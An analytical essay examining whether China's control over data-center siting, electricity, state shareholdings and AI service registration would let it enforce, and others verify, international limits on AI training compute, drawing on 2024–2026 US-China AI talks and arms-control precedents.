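# China's state control over AI computing and the enforcement of international AI commitments

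## The AI limits under discussion and the Chinese bodies that govern computing

The Chinese state is involved in almost every stage of building and running an AI data center. Central planners guide where the centers are built, state-owned companies deliver the electricity, public shareholders own stakes in some of the firms that hold the chips, and an internet regulator registers AI services before the public can use them. These powers matter abroad because the United States and China have been talking, on and off since 2024, about the risks of AI. If the talks produced a limit on the technology, Beijing would have to impose it on its own companies and cities, and other governments would have to decide whether to rely on that enforcement. A state with power over data centers may still fail to make local officials use it. It may also enforce a limit for a year and then lose interest, or comply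 in full but be unable to prove it to a rival.

### Compute, chips and training runs

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialized chips that do huge numbers of simple multiplications at once. The American company Nvidia designs the leading ones, and Huawei makes the main Chinese alternative. An AI data center holds thousands of these chips, fast links that let them work on a single task, and enough power and cooling to run them.

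In a training run, which can last for months, a developer feeds a model text or other data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts that data well. The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

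A data center's computing capacity is measured as a speed, usually in EFLOPS, or quintillions of operations per second. A site rated at 10 EFLOPS that runs at 40 percent of its rating would take about three and a half months to train the model above. Chips work faster on less precise numbers, so the same site can have several EFLOPS ratings, depending on which precision the owner quotes. A rating also covers only what the chips could do, and the same machines that train a model can run finished ones for customers or stand idle.

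Limits on AI are often limits on compute because algorithms and data are so hard to control. A new algorithm fits in a short paper, and data is easy to copy. Chips come from a few factories, and large numbers of them need big buildings and a lot of power. A developer can also estimate how many FLOP a training run will use before it starts, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume "systemic risk" in a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. American export controls follow similar reasoning. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under license, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Earlier that week, the Commerce Department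 had moved to further restrict Chinese access to chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centers.

Compute is only a proxy for the AI capabilities people worry about, and anyone who sets a compute cap has to plan on revising it. Developers learn to get more out of each FLOP, so a fixed cap permits more capable models every year. A company can also reach a given capability with less compute by training a small model on the output of a stronger one.

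### What a state could promise

The commitments under discussion differ greatly in what they require a government to do at home. Incident notification is the least demanding and does not require a government to restrain anybody. Each side promises to tell the other when an AI system causes serious harm or comes close. To keep that promise, a government must define a reportable incident, require companies to report quickly, and authorize an office to pass bad news to a rival.

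Human control of military AI means that a person decides on the use of force. The armed forces are responsible for this, through orders, training and the design of weapons. Civilian data centers are barely involved, so a state's powers over computing do little to help it keep a commitment to human control.

Testing before release is a limit that applies to the companies developing AI models. It requires someone to decide which models must be tested, evaluate them competently, and have the power to withhold a model from release. The United States has partly put such a system in place. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 that encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release for a classified evaluation, although participation is voluntary.

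A cap on training compute forbids training runs above a set number of FLOP. To enforce it, officials must know who holds large numbers of chips, tell training apart from other uses, and add up work that a company has split between sites. They must also intervene before the run ends, because a finished model is a file that people can copy.

A halt to frontier training would stop work on the most capable new models for some period. It would be enforced in much the same way as a cap, but the burden would be far greater. Expensive chips would lose one of their main uses, every company would fear that a competitor was cheating, and officials would have to keep restricting firms that they had spent years promoting. China's powers over data centers, electricity and chips are relevant mainly to the cap and the halt.

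### What the United States and China have agreed

No US-China understanding on AI so far comes close to a cap. The two governments agreed to hold talks on AI after their leaders met in San Francisco in 2023, and officials first met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, according to CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television feature. In Lima that November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society blames their staffing by diplomats and security officials who, it says, had neither technical capacity nor authority over advanced models. In June 2026, it still considered the Lima statement the only concrete US-China understanding on AI.

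By then a second attempt was under way. After President Donald Trump's summit in Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese government announced an AI dialogue as a formal outcome. A month later, Washington had not issued a matching statement. The first session took place in September, as part of the trade negotiations. A commerce ministry spokesman said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that it was held at the eighth round of economic and trade consultations. Because the dialogue is part of the trade negotiations, the treasury secretary has become the main American voice on AI risk in these talks.

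Xi's state visit to Washington later that month put the arrangement's terms in writing. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly the same. Both provide for a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House text uses "super intelligence", or "SI", Trump's preferred name for AI, and puts the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council's text uses "AI" and "in November 2026". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to use the new name, but the Chinese text does not support this.

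The shared gap is more serious than the difference in names. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society told CCTV News that he understood the channel to be already operating. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Neither side treated the dialogue as a step towards binding rules. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman welcomed further talks but named the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI worldwide.

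The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that, before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. After the meeting, he instead announced an agreement on military AI. He told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first commitment would cover even one drone choosing a target, while the second is limited to major actions and does not cover smaller ones.

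The Chinese account of the same meeting mentions neither military decisions nor any session of the AI dialogue. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, written for the state news agency Xinhua, 杨 and 王 (2026) reported that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI security risks and to keep AI under human control at all times. They listed "super intelligence", along with farm goods and energy, among the fields in which Trump wanted more cooperation. Xi had already used the phrase about human control in Shanghai in July, in a speech about laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response (CCTV News, *独家视频丨习近平：确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下*, 2026). An official in Beijing could fairly read the Shenzhen wording as a restatement of existing policy.

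The military understanding therefore rests mainly on Bessent's word. More than a week later, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The leaders are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. In a Caixin opinion piece, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argued that notification helps only after something has gone wrong, so the natural next subject for the talks is what developers must do before they release a powerful system. His proposal would still not cover training compute.

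### Who controls computing in China

No single Chinese ministry could carry out a limit on compute, because the powers needed are spread across planners, regulators, state-owned companies and local governments.

| Body | What it controls |
|---|---|
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Central planning; shapes investment, project approval and energy policy, including for data centers |
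| National Data Administration | Data policy and much of the work on a national computing network; founded in 2023 under the NDRC |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industrial policy, telecom licensing, and technical standards for hardware and computing |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Online content and data security; filing of algorithms and registration of generative AI services |
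| National Energy Administration and the grid companies | The administration regulates the power sector; State Grid and China Southern Power Grid connect large users to supply |
| State telecom carriers | China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom own the main networks and run data centers and cloud services |
| Provinces and cities | Land, local permits, subsidies and locally owned state firms |
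| Private cloud and model companies | Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and others rent out computing; firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot train models |

The NDRC comes closest to being the lead agency for the physical side of AI. Asia Society notes its growing influence but says it focuses on data centers and industrial policy and gives little attention to the safety of advanced models. The National Data Administration's job includes reducing big technology firms' control over their data, and companies reportedly resisted its early attempts to take an inventory of what they held.

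MIIT shares responsibility for hardware with SASAC, the commission that holds the central government's stakes in state-owned companies, including the telecom carriers. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing oversees both, which gives him influence over computing infrastructure and the rules on buying foreign AI chips for state systems. *China's AI Policies* (Jernite, Chen and colleagues) notes that SASAC uses the powers of a shareholder, not a regulator. CAC is in a separate chain of command and answers to a Communist Party commission in which Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, holds a post, so its warnings about AI are likely to reach top leaders quickly.

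Provinces have little legal room to resist the central government. The current Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) binds government bodies across the country, and local regulations that contradict national law are invalid. However, this legal hierarchy is poor evidence that local governments comply, and cities have their own reasons to want data centers.

Officials enforcing any cap might have to watch many private companies. Jernite and colleagues counted the organizations that had published an original model of at least 250 billion parameters on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, since the start of 2025. Fifteen were Chinese and four were American. The count gives a rough idea of how many Chinese developers there are, but it does not rank the two countries because it leaves out American developers that keep their largest models private.

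Foreign governments mostly meet the foreign and commerce ministries rather than these bodies. Asia Society judges that neither ministry has the domestic authority to make the planners, the security services and the army comply. The armed forces track commercial AI through a separate channel under the Central Military Commission. Most of the specialists who can test advanced models work in institutes without regulatory power.

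## The argument from state control to credible compliance

So many Chinese bodies have power over computing that it is tempting to assume Beijing could keep any promise it made about AI. If officials can cut off a data center's electricity, they can presumably stop it from training a forbidden model. Much more has to be true, however, before Washington could rely on a Chinese commitment. The full argument has five premises:

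1. The state's levers reach the compute that matters.
2. The central government can see how companies use that compute.
3. Companies and local officials obey.
4. The leadership will want to keep the commitment later as well as now.
5. Foreign governments can confirm that it does.

### Control and enforcement capacity

A lever is a power the state already holds over computing, such as a permit, an electricity connection, a shareholding or a filing duty. The state has control if its levers reach the chips a company would use to break the limit, but some of those chips may be out of reach. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites a Reuters review of more than fifty public tender documents, which found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted American chips through cloud services. If the rented chips are in another country,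 no Chinese grid company can cut their power. Beijing would have to learn of the contract and then punish the customer instead.

Officials also need to know what the chips are being used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies four ways to get around a rule on large-scale computing. A company can describe its work falsely, or describe it honestly and hope nobody notices that it breaks the rule. It can also run undeclared work on a cluster the authorities know about, or build a secret one. Baker and colleagues were thinking of foreign inspectors, but a regulator in Beijing would face the same four problems with a Chinese company, though with far better access. Electricity records might expose a secret cluster, but they would be much less help in telling a forbidden training run from ordinary work for customers.

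Some treaties are harder to comply with than others. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) contrasts the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 with agreements to cut sulfur dioxide. Only governments test nuclear weapons, so any government can comply with a test ban by not testing. Sulfur dioxide comes from power stations and cars, so a government that promises to reduce it needs laws, detailed regulations, technical judgment and money. A cap on training compute is closer to the sulfur case, because companies do most of the training. Beijing could pass every law the agreement called for without changing what companies do in their data centers.

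If the first three premises hold, China has enforcement capacity, meaning the central government can make companies and local officials obey a rule. This capacity is valuable, but it does not determine which rule the government will choose to enforce next year.

### Credibility and verifiability

Credibility, the degree to which others have reason to expect the leadership to keep a commitment when breaking it becomes attractive, depends on the fourth premise. A government might accept a cap while its companies are behind and regret it once they catch up, and state control over data centers does not constrain the leaders who exercise it. Whether anything else would constrain them depends on Chinese politics and on what Beijing would lose by reneging.

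Verifiability, which depends on the fifth premise, is the degree to which a foreign government can confirm compliance without relying on the other state's word. Foreign governments would start with large gaps in what they know. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them and assigned another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. Satellites can reliably detect a data center above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, if nobody is trying to hide it, but Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They also do not analyze how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, which the fifth premise requires.

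Credibility and verifiability can partly substitute for each other. If Washington could detect a breach within weeks, it could sign an agreement with a leadership it distrusted, because it would have time to respond. If it could verify very little, it would need strong reasons to believe that the leadership wanted the limit for its own sake.

### Unauthorized and state-backed violations

An unauthorized violation is a breach by a company or local government against the central government's wishes. In a state-backed violation, the central government orders the breach, protects it or knowingly tolerates it.

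Suppose a company in a western province starts a training run above the cap, and the city helps hide it because it wants the tax revenue. Beijing has several ways to respond, and each one worsens the company's prospects. The grid company can report how much power the site uses and then disconnect it, the NDRC can refuse the city's next project, and a state shareholder can demand the manager's dismissal.

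Now suppose that Beijing ordered the same run. The grid company gives the site priority, the planners approve an extension, and the regulator knows not to ask questions. The state still has all its means of control, but it uses them to carry out the violation. The Soviet Union did something similar when it built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The 1972 treaty on missile defenses required radars of this kind to be on the edge of the national territory, but this one was some 700 kilometers from the nearest border. Chayes and Chayes regard most American charges of Soviet arms control violations as open to dispute, but not this one. Moscow's command over land, labor and electricity did not prevent the breach, because Moscow used it to build the radar.

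A foreign government that discovers a breach may not know whether the other government chose to renege or could not deliver at home what it had promised. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, calls these voluntary and involuntary defection, and warns that a clever negotiator may pass off the first as the second. Baker and colleagues suggest a duty to report violations as a partial remedy. A host government should normally learn of a violation on its territory before foreign inspectors do, so other governments can treat it as complicit if it stays silent.

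China's reputation for control therefore both helps and hurts Beijing. The more powerful the state appears, the less others will believe that it did not know about a violation. If the central government sees much less than outsiders assume, the reporting test will sometimes wrongly indicate a conspiracy when the government did not know.

### When a penalty deters a company

Economists have a simple way to work out whether a company would risk an unauthorized violation. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offense when they expect to do better from it than from other uses of their time and resources. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, took the expected punishment to be, as a first approximation, the probability of punishment times its size. For a company that cares only about its average return, the threat is sufficient when

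*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that the state detects and punishes the breach, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain.

Suppose an illegal training run would earn a company 10 billion yuan and the penalty is 50 billion (both figures are invented). If the company keeps its gain even when caught, the chance of detection must exceed 10/50, or 20 percent, to deter the company. If officials also destroy the model and so wipe out the gain, the threshold falls to 10/60, or about 17 percent. If the gain were 60 billion yuan and the company kept it, a penalty of 50 billion would not deter it even if detection were certain.

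The state can raise the penalty, the chance of detection, or both:

| Lever | Effect on the penalty | Effect on detection |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity supply | Disconnection stops all of a site's business | Power records can reveal an undeclared or unusually busy site |
| Project approval | Planners can refuse the company's next data center | Applications give the size and purpose of new sites |
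| State shareholdings | Owners can remove managers | Directors may hear of a run from inside the company |
| Registration of AI services | The regulator can shut a service out of the Chinese market | Little effect during training, since registration comes before public release |
| National computing network | Operators can exclude a company from shared platforms | Connected sites can supply usage data |

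Some of the penalties are already severe. A 2026 article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, reports that skipping or failing registration for an AI model can lead to removal from app stores, fines or suspension. These penalties could ruin a company that depends on Chinese customers, but they are less of a threat to one that wants a model for its own research or for sale abroad.

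Very harsh penalties for small violations can remove the incentive to avoid larger ones. In Stigler's example, a thief who would lose a hand for taking five dollars may as well take 5,000. Likewise, if Beijing would destroy a company for going one percent over the cap, a company that has already gone over has no reason to stop there. Beijing might also hesitate to ruin one of its few leading developers, and the company would know it. Improving detection would probably do more for compliance than increasing penalties. In *Deterrence*, a review of criminal justice research, Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters more effectively than the severity of the punishment. Companies may not react as individual offenders do, but the finding is a reason not to judge Chinese enforcement by the size of the threatened punishment.

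Local officials can undo much of this. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a city office has a 60 percent chance of noticing the illegal run and, if it does, only a 30 percent chance of telling Beijing. The central government then has an 18 percent chance of hearing about the run through the city, just below the 20 percent needed in the first example. Stigler advised giving enforcement agencies incentives as well as a mandate. For a Chinese city, that would mean making the penalty for hiding a violation worse than losing the data center.

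In a state-backed violation, *F* is zero, and the company may be punished if it refuses to take part. Compliance then depends on how the leadership weighs what it would gain, how likely foreign governments are to find out, and what they would do about it. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls and matching violations among the possible responses. China's domestic controls do not increase these penalties, and they can make the violation easier to hide.

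### Control without trust, and trust without control

North Korea is a clear case of a state that can enforce its decisions at home but has little credibility abroad. It has broken several nuclear agreements, and weak central government was hardly the reason. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2018) lists North Korean violations of five such agreements and of Security Council resolutions. According to *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties*, the governing body of the International Atomic Energy Agency declared the country in breach of its safeguards agreement as early as 1993.

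A government can also enforce a rule in good faith without other countries being able to verify it. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration wanted to develop space-based missile defenses, and Congress insisted that it respect the traditional reading of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Defense Department set up a legal unit to check every proposed test against detailed internal rules, and Chayes and Chayes believe that the unit applied them conscientiously. But the rules were classified, and outsiders could not necessarily observe the design features that made a test lawful. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms.

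Inspections of Iraq's nuclear weapons program revealed the opposite problem. The program had used suppliers in the United States and West Germany, which had both promised to restrict such exports. Chayes and Chayes note that the will and ability to do so were presumably highest in those countries. Their commitment was believable, but some of their companies broke it anyway. Putnam describes a similar worry among German officials in the mid-1980s, who feared that President Reagan could not deliver a promised cut in the US budget deficit, however sincerely he meant it.

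Foreign observers of China usually assume the reverse, that Beijing could enforce a limit on AI but might not want to. The Iraqi case is a reason to also check Beijing's ability to enforce one, since a limit would again depend on companies with a great deal to gain from evading it.

### The optimistic and skeptical views

Optimists can grant that China's leaders are entirely self-interested. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that a disaster caused by AI would hurt Chinese people and threaten the party's rule. The leadership should therefore favor precautions that require little sacrifice, whatever it thinks of the United States. In the July speech on human control of AI, Xi also called for measures to "forestall loss of control", a remark included in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine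 Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety group. Once the leadership had decided on a limit, few people at home could stop it. Another Lawfare article contrasts the many courts, companies and campaigners that shape American AI policy with China's centralized process, in which experts and citizens can comment but have no independent power. Putnam's work gives a reason to expect a signed promise to last: leaders who will meet again are worse off if they renege. On this view, a Chinese signature might be worth more than an American one, because no hostile legislature or new administration would be there to undo it.

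Dodge and Hochberg see the same centralization as the main danger. They argue that Beijing wants AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat. In their view, American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not have to. Foreigners would struggle to prove a violation, since the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign with no visible change in the hardware. Skeptics can add that China has no free press or opposition party to expose a secret program, so strong state control would be a reason to trust China less.

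The skeptics' case is strongest on verification. Even Baker and colleagues, who think states could eventually check each other's large-scale computing, expect that violators could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. But Dodge and Hochberg go too far when they say that computing is not open to inspections or ceilings at all. Large sites are visible, and the strict export controls they favor require governments to keep track of chips. Their evidence about Chinese intentions, mainly trade disputes and German and Soviet treaty violations, justifies suspicion but cannot establish what Beijing would do about a technology its leaders may also fear. American compliance is also less automatic than they suggest. Chayes and Chayes cite a 1972 ruling by a US appeals court that Congress may set a treaty aside if it sees fit.

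The optimists' evidence consists largely of speeches and of interests that could change, which weakens their case. Chinese leaders who fear losing control of AI may fear falling behind even more, and a single breakthrough in either country could shift the balance between those fears.

Optimists and skeptics mostly assume that companies and cities do what Beijing tells them. If that is wrong, the optimists are relying on an enforcement system that does not exist, and the skeptics may mistake a local official's cover-up for a decision by Xi.

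## Data-center planning and the national computing network

Data-center construction is a good test of whether cities and companies do what Beijing tells them, because planners have been trying to steer it for five years and the buildings are hard to hide. The main program, East Data, West Computing, began in 2022 and directs data centers toward designated hubs, many in western regions with plentiful energy. Planners are also building a national computing network, which would connect data centers across China so officials could monitor their capacity and customers could buy it through shared platforms. Both projects influence where computing happens, but a cap on training compute would also require control over what the machines are used for.

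### How the hubs work

The NDRC and three other central bodies designed the system in their *Implementation Plan for Computing Hubs* (2021), issued that May. They chose eight regions as hubs. Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao area and Chengdu-Chongqing have the most users, while Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia have renewable energy and a suitable climate. The plan called for grouping each hub's large data centers into clusters, normally at most two in each of the first four hubs and one in each of the others. This allowed twelve clusters, of which the authorities had approved ten by early 2022, according to China Daily's *National computing network to synergize east and west* (2022).

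Planners divide computing work between regions according to how much delay it can tolerate. Self-driving cars and stock exchanges need computers nearby, while a training run can take place a thousand kilometers from its developer. The National Data Administration told the *People's Daily* in January 2024 that AI training was among the work that should move west. If the move succeeds, much of the activity that a cap would restrict will take place in a few locations that planners know well.

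Hub status mostly brings benefits. The 2021 plan offered eligible projects in the clusters help with energy quotas, which limit how much energy they may use. In a 2022 notice, Gansu's provincial government added incentives for the cluster at Qingyang. Companies there could get land for as little as 70 percent of the national minimum price for industrial sites, pay corporate income tax at 15 percent and avoid the capacity charge on their electricity bills until the end of 2025. Elsewhere in the province, cities and counties were generally forbidden to offer land or tax breaks for new data centers, and projects had to find their energy quotas locally.

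The incentives seem to have worked. Qingyang had no large server halls when it joined the program in 2021, but by the end of 2025 it had more than 110 EFLOPS of computing capacity and planned 22 more data center buildings for 2026, according to People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026). Planners can clearly attract construction to a place that had none. Qingyang is weaker evidence that they can stop companies from building where they prefer, since cheap land and power are good reasons to go there anyway.

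### Who can refuse a project

Central bodies review the plans for whole hubs, while local governments handle most individual sites. The 2021 plan required each region to submit a proposal to the four central bodies for evaluation, covering the location, size and energy use of its clusters and the entry standards for data centers. China Securities Journal (2022) reported that the approved western hubs were still drafting their entry standards in June 2022. A company generally files an ordinary investment project with the local authorities and does not need their approval for the investment itself, but the project must pass an energy review, which officials can use to block it.

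Shanghai is one of the more selective cities. District governments screen proposals before the city assesses them. The city's industry and information technology commission, 上海市经济信息化委 (2022), required projects to have at least 18 megawatts of rack power and to generate or support at least 200,000 yuan of revenue per kilowatt each year, or 3.6 billion yuan for the smallest permitted site. The first four projects on the commission's approved list (上海市经济信息化委, 2023) all had exactly 18 megawatts, so builders evidently paid attention to the threshold. Officials also asked what each site would be used for, but their published criteria concern energy and economic value and would not exclude a customer who wanted to train a very large model.

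Gansu's rules are much more welcoming. The province promised "minimal approval" for data centers, accepted incomplete applications and relied on companies' pledges not to split up or fabricate projects. It also gave new kinds of business a two-year grace period, during which officials would guide them into compliance. Because Gansu competes so hard for data centers, it is unlikely to look for reasons to reject them.

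National rules also leave room for exceptions. In their *Special Action Plan for Green and Low-Carbon Data Centers* (2024), the NDRC and its partner agencies called the siting program a "rigid constraint", but the details are less rigid:

| Rule | Type | What officials can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| New projects must comply with energy reviews | Binding | Block a project, or punish a company that builds in violation of the review |
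| Large new sites "should preferentially" go in hub clusters | Strong guidance | Steer a project elsewhere, or justify an exception |
| "In principle", no large new sites in cities that use less than half of their existing racks | Restriction with exceptions | Refuse a project on grounds of oversupply |
| Hub regions should host at least 60 percent of new capacity by the end of 2025 | Target | Judge overall progress, but not reject a particular project |

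The rules for large sites would cover most facilities relevant to a cap. Gansu's threshold is 3,000 racks of 2.5 kilowatts each, or 7.5 megawatts, which is enough power for about 7,500 H100s. A site just below the threshold could still train a model using 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the training would take nearly five months.

### What the computing network does today

Five authorities published a plan for the national computing network in December 2023, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023). The network is part of the current Five-Year Plan. In April 2026, the leadership ranked it alongside the water, electricity, telecommunications, pipeline and logistics networks as basic national infrastructure, as China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) reports. Officials call the layout "8+10+3", for eight hubs,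 ten clusters and three zones for coordinating computing with electricity. One project that coordinates the two opened in Zhongwei, Ningxia, in May 2026. A 500-megawatt solar station there supplies a data center directly, and wind power takes over when the panels are not producing.

Two agencies are building the systems that would manage the network. The National Data Administration is responsible for a monitoring and scheduling platform being tested at Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. MIIT is setting up interconnection nodes, which are regional and industry platforms that use common technical standards. Officials had approved 17 regional nodes by September 2026. Shanghai has a platform of each kind, and the city's data bureau and communications regulator (2026) invited computing suppliers to apply to join both. Suppliers that join must report their capacity and normally commit for at least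 a year, but the notice does not require every data center in the city to apply.

Under MIIT's construction scheme for the nodes, a supplier registers with a regional service center and receives a unique identifier for its computing resources, which the national node then records. When a customer submits a request, the node searches for suitable computing capacity and network connections. A reseller or cloud company can then dispatch the job. Companies build the parts that serve the market, while the local communications regulator manages the identifiers and security monitoring.

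Much of this is a marketplace that is already operating. The national service platform has more than 10,000 business users, 200 suppliers and 2,000 computing products, according to China Daily. Some sites also share work. Cao Zhiguang, a vice president of the computer maker Sugon's Henan subsidiary, said in July 2026 that a center in Zhengzhou was connected to the national scheduling system. He said that moving work between centers and smoothing out peaks had raised utilization from below 50 percent to full load. Cao's company has an interest in the project's success, but the example shows that scheduling across sites is technically possible.

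Nationwide scheduling is much less advanced. In June 2026, the National Data Administration had not completed the full version of its platform. Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's scheduling product, told People's Daily that it was still an open question whether the country needed a unified scheduling authority. The same month, a Peng Cheng Laboratory researcher said in Xinwen Lianbo's *A Rapidly Expanding Computing Network Set to Create Millions of Jobs* (2026) that a "command-and-control center" for large computing tasks was under development. The fiber connections between east and west were also lagging behind the new data centers.

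Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026) reports that the national platform has achieved "integrated nationwide computing power monitoring and coordination", but its examples are a product catalog and on-demand access for developers, neither of which requires the power to give a data center orders. By contrast, 中国信通院's *算力互联网体系架构研究报告(2025 年)* (2026), a state research institute's report from January, described computing resources that users could not find, dispatch or use well, and a patchwork of separate networks run by telecom carriers, local governments and supercomputing centers.

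Chongqing's draft plan, *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案（2025—2027年）*, aimed for 30 EFLOPS of centrally scheduled AI capacity in 2025 and 110 EFLOPS in 2027. The final version (2026) lowered the 2027 target to 100 EFLOPS, which is less than 5 percent of the AI capacity China already had in June 2026.

The network's official target is also narrower than its name suggests. MIIT's *Action Plan for Interconnected Computing Power* (2025) sets a goal of connecting most of the country's "public" computing power by 2028. The plan does not define "public", but it mainly describes capacity that suppliers offer to customers. A technology company that trains models on its own chips may therefore have no reason to connect them.

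### How much capacity there is, and who holds it

China had 2,185 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity in June 2026, according to official figures. This was 177 percent more than a year earlier, which implies about 790 EFLOPS in June 2025. Local governments often count in PFLOPS, or "P", of which 1,000 make one EFLOPS. An H100 performs about one PFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for AI training. If the official figure uses the same precision, it corresponds to roughly 2.2 million H100s. Neither China Daily nor Xinhua states the precision, so the conversion is only a guide.

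Older totals measure something different from the 2026 figure, so a growth rate calculated between them would have no clear meaning. For the end of 2022, 中国信通院's *中国综合算力评价白皮书(2023 年)* (2023) gives 180 EFLOPS, which combines general-purpose computing, AI computing and supercomputers. The same institute's *中国算力发展指数白皮书(2023 年)* (2023) gives 302 EFLOPS, based on servers shipped over six years instead of data centers in operation. South China Morning Post's *China aims to bring mega computing network online by next year* reports a third total, 197 EFLOPS, from MIIT.

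The eight hubs had more than 80 percent of AI capacity by March 2026, according to People's Daily. That share does not by itself show that the planners changed where capacity was built, because the hubs include the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. A 2023 article on the Huanqiu news site noted that about 80 percent of data centers were already in the richer, more populous parts of the country before the program had much time to work. Growth in the western clusters is better evidence of the planners' influence. Qingyang is one example, and another is the Inner Mongolian city of Hohhot, which has passed 125 EFLOPS, 96 percent of it for AI (廉, 2026).

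Data centers in the hubs are not necessarily state-owned. China Daily reported that 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had operations in Inner Mongolia by mid-2026, with a combined investment of more than 200 billion yuan. Xinhua counted 36 data centers in Langfang, near Beijing, that serve companies including Huawei and JD.com. The owner of a building also may not control the chips inside it, since a state carrier can rent space to a private company that brings its own servers. The official totals do not separate state from private capacity, and the hub figures are not enough to work out the split reliably.

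Private companies hold a substantial share. Tencent alone made capital investments of 79.2 billion yuan in 2025 and 31.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (China Securities Journal, 2026), although not all of this went into AI chips. The company wanted to buy more chips but could not get enough.

### What planners could stop

Planners have a good chance of stopping a large new site. They can reject its energy review, deny it land or cite a surplus of racks in the city. Gansu applied its new siting rules to approved projects that had not started construction, so an earlier approval does not always protect a builder. The main weakness is that the officials who would reject a site often work for the governments that want the investment.

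Planners have much less power over an existing site's customers. The hub rules cover location, energy, equipment and occupancy, but they do not authorize planners to order a site to turn away a particular customer. A node might refuse to register a supplier or list its products, which would hurt a business that depends on the platform. The supplier could still sign private contracts, however, and the refusal would matter little to a company with its own cluster. Beijing may be able to order a site to turn away a customer through powers outside data-center planning, such as its ownership of the telecom carriers.

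Halting a running job is harder still. The current computing platforms can remove a data center from their listings but cannot stop the jobs already running there. In this they differ from the power grid, to which officials like to compare the computing network, because a grid dispatcher can order a power station to reduce its output. Under MIIT's scheme, dispatch begins when a customer requests capacity, and the published procedure has no step for officials to cancel a job against the customer's will. The command center in Shenzhen could change this, because software that assigns work to a data center can usually be built to cancel it as well, but it could cancel only work that went through the system.

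Some companies don't want officials to allocate computing capacity. Fang Lei, who chairs a cloud company, told China Securities Journal that the state should provide the underlying infrastructure and customers should decide how to divide their work between suppliers. He noted that fast connections already let a model developer buy capacity from two companies and use both sites together. This is good for competition, but it would make a cap on training compute harder to enforce, because officials would have to notice that two modest contracts were for the same training run.

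Existing capacity also limits what control over construction can achieve. A 10-EFLOPS cluster is big enough for a training run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but it makes up less than half a percent of the national total. Even if China refused every new data center, it would still have more than enough computing power to break a cap at that level. Control over new sites would matter more for slowing the next generation of models. Almost two-thirds of the AI capacity in the June 2026 count was added in the previous year, so a construction freeze could soon hold companies back, unless they installed new chips in existing buildings.

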